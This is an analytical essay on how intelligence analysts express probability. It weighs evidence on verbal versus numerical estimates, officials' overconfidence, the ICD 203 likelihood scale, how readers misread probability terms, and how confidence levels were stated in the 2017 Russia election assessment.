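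Friedman and colleagues suggest that someone expressing slight doubt in numbers may start from 100 percent and come down to 90 or 95. In words, the same person might choose "very likely", which under ICD 203 can mean as little as 80 percent. They also mention that words may have scored better because the researchers misinterpreted some of them. In this experiment "remote" covered 0 to 14 percent, but many people may keep it for much smaller chances. Someone who believes a statement has a 10 percent chance of being true might then write "very unlikely", and the researchers would score her as if she had meant about 20. Because most people are overconfident, this misunderstanding would improve her score. The gap between words and numbers shrank under the scoring methods that allow for such habits, but it did not disappear.

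The gap was largest among the least accurate people. Without the worst quarter of the officials, it fell to 5 percent, and among the better half there was no significant difference. The researchers infer that training or more effort would largely remove the problem. This may be true, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears. If writing numbers pushed some people into the worse half, excluding that half also excludes the people whose accuracy suffered most.

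This is consistent with the finding that rounding makes forecasts less accurate. The rounding study removed detail from judgments that people had already made. Here, two groups made their judgments in different ways, and the scoring removed fine detail from both. A person can write numbers that are too extreme and still know which of two events is more likely, and putting both events in one bin would then lose that information.

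The two effects work in opposite directions, however. Rounding to the ICD 203 terms worsened the average tournament forecaster's accuracy score by 0.7 percent. Asking officials for numbers worsened their scores by 8 percent when the researchers used the same ICD 203 ranges. The studies used different people and questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But an agency that told untrained analysts to switch from words to numbers could easily lose more accuracy than it gained.

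### How overconfident officials are

Friedman later gave similar surveys at military colleges in the United States, Canada, Norway and Italy. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he reports 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

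When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their mean Brier score was 0.280, so the average official would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything, which scores 0.250.

The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for those they gave a 90 percent chance. But overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them. A 90 percent estimate for statements that are true 57 percent of the time has an expected score of 0.354, whereas an estimate of 57 percent would have a better score, 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the officials would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain.

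The officials Friedman surveyed also leaned toward believing whatever possibility they were asked about. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. They added up to 110 percent, and the sum was above 100 for 244 of the 280 questions he tested this way. If a president asks an adviser "how likely is it that bin Laden is in the house?", the adviser may therefore give a higher figure than if the president asks about everyone who might be living there. Friedman recommends that analysts estimate the chances of several explanations side by side.

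People outside government are overconfident too. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* quotes Friedman as finding similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

About two minutes of training slightly improved officials' estimates. Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials material to read that showed how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that nearly all of those participants should have been less certain. These officials had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the material. Lower scores are better, so this was an improvement of about 6 percent. Friedman estimates that 91 percent of the improvement came from less extreme answers. Even the trained officials did worse on average than someone who always answered 50 percent, and they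 took the survey straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

Kelly and Mandel found a similar result for a longer course in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. When the analysts had to give ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer, their ranges were too narrow at first and better after the course. But on true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so afterward. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The course seems to have taught them to be less confident in general, without making them better at telling when they were right.

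### Whether words show the same bias

Some officials in the 2025 study answered in words, and they were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. Friedman concludes that the choice between words and numbers made no meaningful difference to his results, which seems hard to reconcile with the 14 percent gap in 2017.

Friedman's own figures suggest that officials were overconfident with both words and numbers, but more so with numbers. "Almost certain" covered roughly the top 14 points of the scale, and its midpoint, 93 percent, was about 25 points higher than the share of those statements that were true. When officials wrote 95 percent, they were right only 62 percent of the time, a gap of 33 points. The contrast is sharper at the bottom of the scale. Statements that officials called "remote" were true 12 percent of the time, which is within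 the term's intended range, but statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. These comparisons are rough, because only four rounds of the survey offered words and the questions changed between rounds, but they agree with the 2017 experiment, which chose at random who used words.

The two studies are also not independent, because the War College class that took the 2015 survey is one of the nineteen groups in the 2025 study. Its 208 members made 7,280 estimates in the 2015 experiment. If about half of those were in words, they account for roughly a quarter of the 13,480 verbal estimates in the 2025 study. The 2025 study is much stronger evidence that officials are overconfident than that words and numbers are interchangeable.

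### Survey answers and finished intelligence

Officials taking Friedman's surveys answer 30 or 40 questions in one sitting and cannot look anything up or ask a colleague. Friedman accepts that the surveys therefore measure intuition and not the quality of finished work. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis, and because senior leaders often make decisions without much analysis. The Bush administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

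In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, made between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit. The mean Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. The analysts were underconfident, in that events they considered likely happened more often than they estimated, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious about hard questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers.

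These analysts used numbers and were still cautious, which counts against the view that numbers inevitably lead to extreme judgments. But they chose from a fixed set of nine values, and the numbers appeared only in internal drafts. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 2,013 forecasts expressed only in words, and again found good calibration and underconfidence. The way the unit worked may have mattered more than whether analysts used numbers or words. Managers reviewed each forecast, and analysts consulted other experts and knew they would have to defend what they wrote.

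Question difficulty may also explain part of the contrast. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and Friedman's survey questions were evidently hard. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts, and some were fairly safe, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. But Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain the underconfidence, because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder questions. Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out forecasts too vague to score, though the results remained good when they counted those as 50 percent.

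Other evidence from real intelligence work is mixed. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Another study, of 99 forecasts by US analysts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

Because the Canadian unit had recorded numerical forecasts, Mandel and Barnes could correct its bias afterwards. For instance, they changed forecasts of 60 percent to 75 percent, and forecasts of 75 percent to 90 percent. The typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They warn other agencies against copying it without studying their own records.

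The same caution applies to Friedman's practical advice to treat an outcome that seems likely as closer to 60 percent than 90. Following it would have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock worry that general warnings against overconfidence will push analysts into underconfidence and make their reports less informative. An agency has to know which way its analysts err before it can train them properly. Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies do not know this because they do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

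## What the findings mean for the ICD 203 scale

An agency that wants to act on Friedman's findings has to start from ICD 203, whose rules on likelihood have not changed since 2015. ODNI has since amended the directive to require annual training in its standards and to make the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias and political pressure, more independent. ICD 203 still appears in an archived July 2026 copy of ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. According to a notice on that page, intelligence policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction", so the rules could still change.

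### What the directive permits

A report that expresses a likelihood "must use" one of the directive's two rows of seven terms. The directive has no rule about adding a number, so "likely (75 percent)" seems to comply because it includes a required term, but "a 75 percent chance" on its own does not. A cautious manager might read "must use" as excluding everything else. But agencies may write supplementary standards for their own missions, so an agency could probably ask for numbers without waiting for ODNI.

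Numbers make some of the directive's other requirements easier to meet. Analysts should express judgments "as clearly and precisely as possible", and their customers should receive the message the analysts intended. The scale can make this hard because it has no term for a chance below 1 percent, though a one-in-a-thousand risk of nuclear war might call for a different response from a one-in-a-hundred risk. Neighboring ranges also share endpoints, so an 80 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

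In a 2015 note, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, rejected the use of percentages in its products. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* reproduces the agency's guidelines from that year and the National Intelligence Council's from 2017. Both tell analysts to express probability in words. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried percentages in 1976 but dropped the experiment.

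### Four ways to report a 75 percent chance

An analyst who thinks an event 75 percent likely could report it in four ways.

| What the reader sees | Is detail lost to rounding? | Can the reader mistake the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| likely | Yes | Easily |
| likely (55–80%) | Yes | Less easily |
| likely (75%) | No | Hardly |
| 75% | No | Hardly |

Friedman and his coauthors recommend adding numbers to the words, as in the third row. The fourth row gives the reader no more information than the third and seems to break the directive. The second row is the easiest change, because analysts could go on thinking in words while an editor added the ranges. It would also avoid the more extreme estimates that officials gave when Friedman asked them for numbers. Since rounding to the ICD 203 terms lowers the average forecaster's accuracy by only 0.7 percent, an agency that has not trained its analysts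 might do best to start with the ranges. But a range would not help a president whose threshold for action falls inside it, and it would leave out some of what the best forecasters know.

In the CIA journal's review, Charles Heard notes that Friedman wants single figures such as 75 percent, not an analyst's own range such as 70 to 85. Heard calls this more radical than what nearly all advocates of numbers propose. But there is a good reason for it, because a range of 70 to 85 percent doesn't show which figure the analyst would bet on, or whether the width reflects thin evidence or disagreement among colleagues. An analyst can give one figure and explain those doubts separately.

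The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* proposes replacing the seven terms of the ICD 203 scale with four broad bands. Its author, who finds the current scale too fine, has sat through debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" and thinks "likely" would have been enough for the customer. The rounding study suggests the change would reduce accuracy somewhat, since three equal bins reduced forecasters' accuracy by 11.8 percent on average, although the loss from four would depend on where the boundaries fell. The better argument for the proposal is that a fine scale does no good if analysts ignore it, but that is also an argument for writing the number, which requires no scale.

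The numbers are one part of a wider set of norms. An Air Force major's review lists the four elements of what Friedman calls his basic standard. Analysts should describe the uncertainty around their predictions, do so consistently, separate probability from confidence, and stop relying on relative probability. A general gives a relative probability by saying that more troops would improve the odds of victory without saying what those odds are. ICD 203 includes the other three elements but has no rule on relative probability. It also applies only to intelligence agencies, so it would not have covered the Joint Chiefs' estimate of a "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs.

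### How readers understand the words

Misreading a term reduces accuracy beyond the loss from rounding. Suppose an analyst correctly puts the chance of an event at 85 percent and writes "very likely". A reader who takes this to mean 87.5 percent, the midpoint under ICD 203, can expect a Brier score about 0.5 percent worse than if the analyst had given the number. A reader who takes it to mean 70 percent can expect a score about 18 percent worse. Friedman's tournament data could not measure the loss from misreading.

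In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues tested how readers interpret probability terms. In their first study, about 170 people in Britain and 200 in Australia read eight sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, and gave their best estimate of what each term meant. The IPCC has its own scale, on which "very likely" means a chance above 90 percent. Although participants could consult the official table as they read, only 27 percent of the British estimates and 25 percent of the Australian ones fell within the official ranges.

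Ho and colleagues then tried to fit the scale to how readers interpret its terms. They asked roughly 340 Americans for the lowest, highest and best number for each term, and used the answers to work out how well each term described any given percentage. They assigned each term the part of the scale that it described better than the other terms did.

| Term | IPCC range | Range from readers' usage |
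|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

The new ranges matched more of the estimates, but still only 50 percent of the British ones and 45 percent of the Australian ones. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because "very likely" now covers 25 percentage points instead of 10, and estimates are more likely to fall within a wider range.

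Defining the words the way readers understand them can also increase the accuracy lost to rounding. If the midpoint of each range is used, the IPCC's "very likely" rounds a 97 percent forecast to 95 percent, which reduces accuracy by about 1.4 percent. The readers' definition rounds it to 87.5 percent, which reduces accuracy by about 31 percent. ICD 203 avoids much of this loss with its narrow top term, but only by giving words stricter meanings than many readers expect. Analysts who put a number beside the word don't have to choose between a scale that suits readers and one that preserves detail.

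The second study by Ho and colleagues is closer to intelligence work, though much smaller. Thirty-four Canadian analysts rated how well each multiple of 10 percent, from 0 to 100, could substitute for each of eight common probability terms. The researchers built new scales from these ratings and tested them against how 27 British analysts used the terms. The new scales fitted that usage better than the scales of Britain's Defence Intelligence and the National Intelligence Council did. The Council's ranges were the same as ICD 203's. The analysts rated the terms in isolation, so the study doesn't show how policymakers would read them in a finished report.

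The two official scales also differed from each other. At the time, "unlikely" meant 20 to 45 percent in an American report and 15 to 20 percent in a British one. An American who applied the American scale to a British report could have mistaken a 17 percent chance for one twice as large.

Readers can mishandle numbers too. Heard accepts much of Friedman's criticism of Obama for treating the Abbottabad estimates as fifty-fifty, and thinks policymakers who ask for probabilities should know how to use them or have someone with them who does.

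### Confidence in place of likelihood

None of the four formats helps if a report doesn't state a likelihood. The January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election is the best-known example. ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), published with the declassified assessment, explains that judgments often include both a likelihood and a confidence level.

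The assessment's key judgments give only confidence levels. The agencies had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election and had come to prefer Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI also had high confidence that Putin aspired to help Trump win, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. The key judgments use "likely" only to describe how Moscow saw Hillary Clinton's chances. The main text uses likelihood terms for smaller points, such as the judgment that Russian military intelligence "probably" began its cyber operations by March 2016. It also uses "most likely", which is not on the scale.

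A reader therefore can't tell what the agencies disagreed about. CIA analysts might have thought it 95 percent likely that Putin wanted to help Trump, and NSA analysts 75 percent. Or both might have said 85 percent and disagreed about the quality of the sources.

Eight years later John Ratcliffe, the CIA director under Trump, ordered a review of the assessment. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found that the assessment as a whole was defensible but that the judgment about helping Trump did not deserve high confidence. The assessment defined high confidence as requiring good information from multiple sources, but this judgment relied on one highly classified report. The reviewers thought the NSA's "moderate" confidence fitted ICD 203 better.

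NSA analysts and a few others had objected to "high confidence" because the source base was small, nothing corroborated it, and there was a "possibility for an alternative judgment". The first two reasons are about the quality of the evidence, but the third is at least partly about whether the judgment was true. The agency used one word, "moderate", to cover all three. The CIA reviewers praised the assessment's clear statements of confidence and did not list the missing likelihoods as a weakness.

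### Dividing confidence into parts

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence mix up three things. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how much a judgment depends on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how widely informed people could differ about the right estimate. The third is responsiveness to new information, which mattered to the timing of the Abbottabad raid. They also object to guidelines that measure confidence by the number of sources, since one decisive source can be enough.

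The CIA's review contains the material for such a statement about the disputed judgment. The evidence was one credible report and inferences from the public behavior of Russian officials and state media. The report had a key clause that, in one officer's words, "five people read five ways". Opinion differed even inside the CIA, where the two leaders of the center responsible for Russia wanted the judgment removed. As for new information, the national intelligence officer for Russia said that more time would have allowed fuller consideration of alternatives and contrary evidence. The public version could not have revealed the secret source, but the president's version could have included all this, which would have given him much more information than "high" or "moderate".

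Friedman and Zeckhauser use the suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria to show how confidence can affect a decision. Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, recalled telling President Bush in 2007 that the reactor was of course part of a weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence because analysts had found no other parts of the program. Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat and declined to attack. The quality of the evidence would not have mattered if Bush had considered only expected value, but he needed evidence that could justify an attack to others.

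Friedman and Zeckhauser also use Al-Kibar to illustrate responsiveness, because the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb and Bush had time to wait for more intelligence. They write in one place that analysts had no reliable evidence of the site's military purpose, and in another that the evidence was more reliable than at Abbottabad. The case is good evidence that a president may hesitate despite a high probability, but it can't show which component of confidence made Bush hesitate.

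The researchers tested the three components separately in an experiment with 223 officials at the National War College in August 2016. The officials judged a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported terrorist plot. In the hostage case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60 or 75 percent. The researchers also varied whether the analysts had a little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed slightly or significantly, and whether further study could substantially change their estimate (responsiveness). Each of these four items had two versions, making sixteen combinations. The researchers expected responsiveness to matter most to the choice between acting and waiting, and the other two to matter most to a decision's politics and ethics.

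Each component had its own influence on the officials' evaluations. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and could consistently tell the three components apart. They had no special training, which is encouraging for anyone who wants analysts to report the components. But the officials read short vignettes that stated each component in its own clause. The results show that officials could use the information when it was presented this way, but not that it improved their decisions.

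An agency could report all three components under the current rules. An analyst might write: "It is likely (75 percent) that the hostages are in the compound. Most of our evidence comes from one source. Our analysts' estimates range from 60 to 85 percent, and we do not expect to learn much more this month." The first sentence gives the likelihood and the others explain how far to trust it, so the two are in separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires. The directive already asks analysts to name, where appropriate, developments that would change their uncertainty, which is close to asking for responsiveness.

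### Would numbers expose analysts to blame?

Explicit estimates are easier to check, which is one reason people avoid them. Ho and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who explain "reasonable doubt" with phrases such as "firmly convinced" partly because a figure like 90 percent could expose errors and lead to someone being held accountable for them. But under ICD 203, at least on paper, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and they should write clearly enough for others to assess their accuracy.

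In chapter 5 of *War and Chance*, Friedman draws on an experiment and a review of past intelligence failures to argue that vagueness makes analysts easier to criticize. A critic can read "a fair chance" in whatever way makes the analyst look worst, which is harder to do with "30 percent". Heard summarizes the historical part of the argument more modestly, writing that failure to engage seriously with uncertainty has drawn blame as often as specific estimates have. If so, analysts have no strong reason to expect numbers to either increase or reduce the blame they face.

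It is hard to tell from past failures whether vague estimates attract more blame than precise ones. Suppose 95 percent of all estimates are vague, and that vague and precise estimates are equally likely to draw blame. About 95 percent of the notorious failures will then involve vague estimates, even though vagueness did not attract the blame. A proper test would compare how often each kind of estimate draws blame, including the many mistaken estimates that nobody complained about. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only the wording of an estimate, but its participants are not defending a failed policy of their own. Heard makes a related point about presidents who later complained that their advisers had been unclear. Policymakers remember their own part in events favorably, so these complaints are weak evidence that clearer estimates would have spared anyone blame.

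Individual cases give Friedman some support. Michael Morell of the CIA wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake on Iraq was never rigorously asking themselves how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion about its weapons. In the Russia case, being explicit hurt the CIA and the FBI, which drew criticism in 2025 for stating too high a confidence level, but it helped the NSA, which had been more cautious and stated a lower one.

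An analyst's ability to defend herself depends on the records her agency keeps. If analysts give 1,000 events a 5 percent chance and are perfectly calibrated, about 50 of those events will happen, and a hostile committee could spend a whole hearing on them. An agency that had scored all 1,000 forecasts could point to the roughly 950 events that didn't happen. Without those records, an analyst questioned about a single bad forecast would have no such evidence, whether she had written "5 percent" or "very unlikely".
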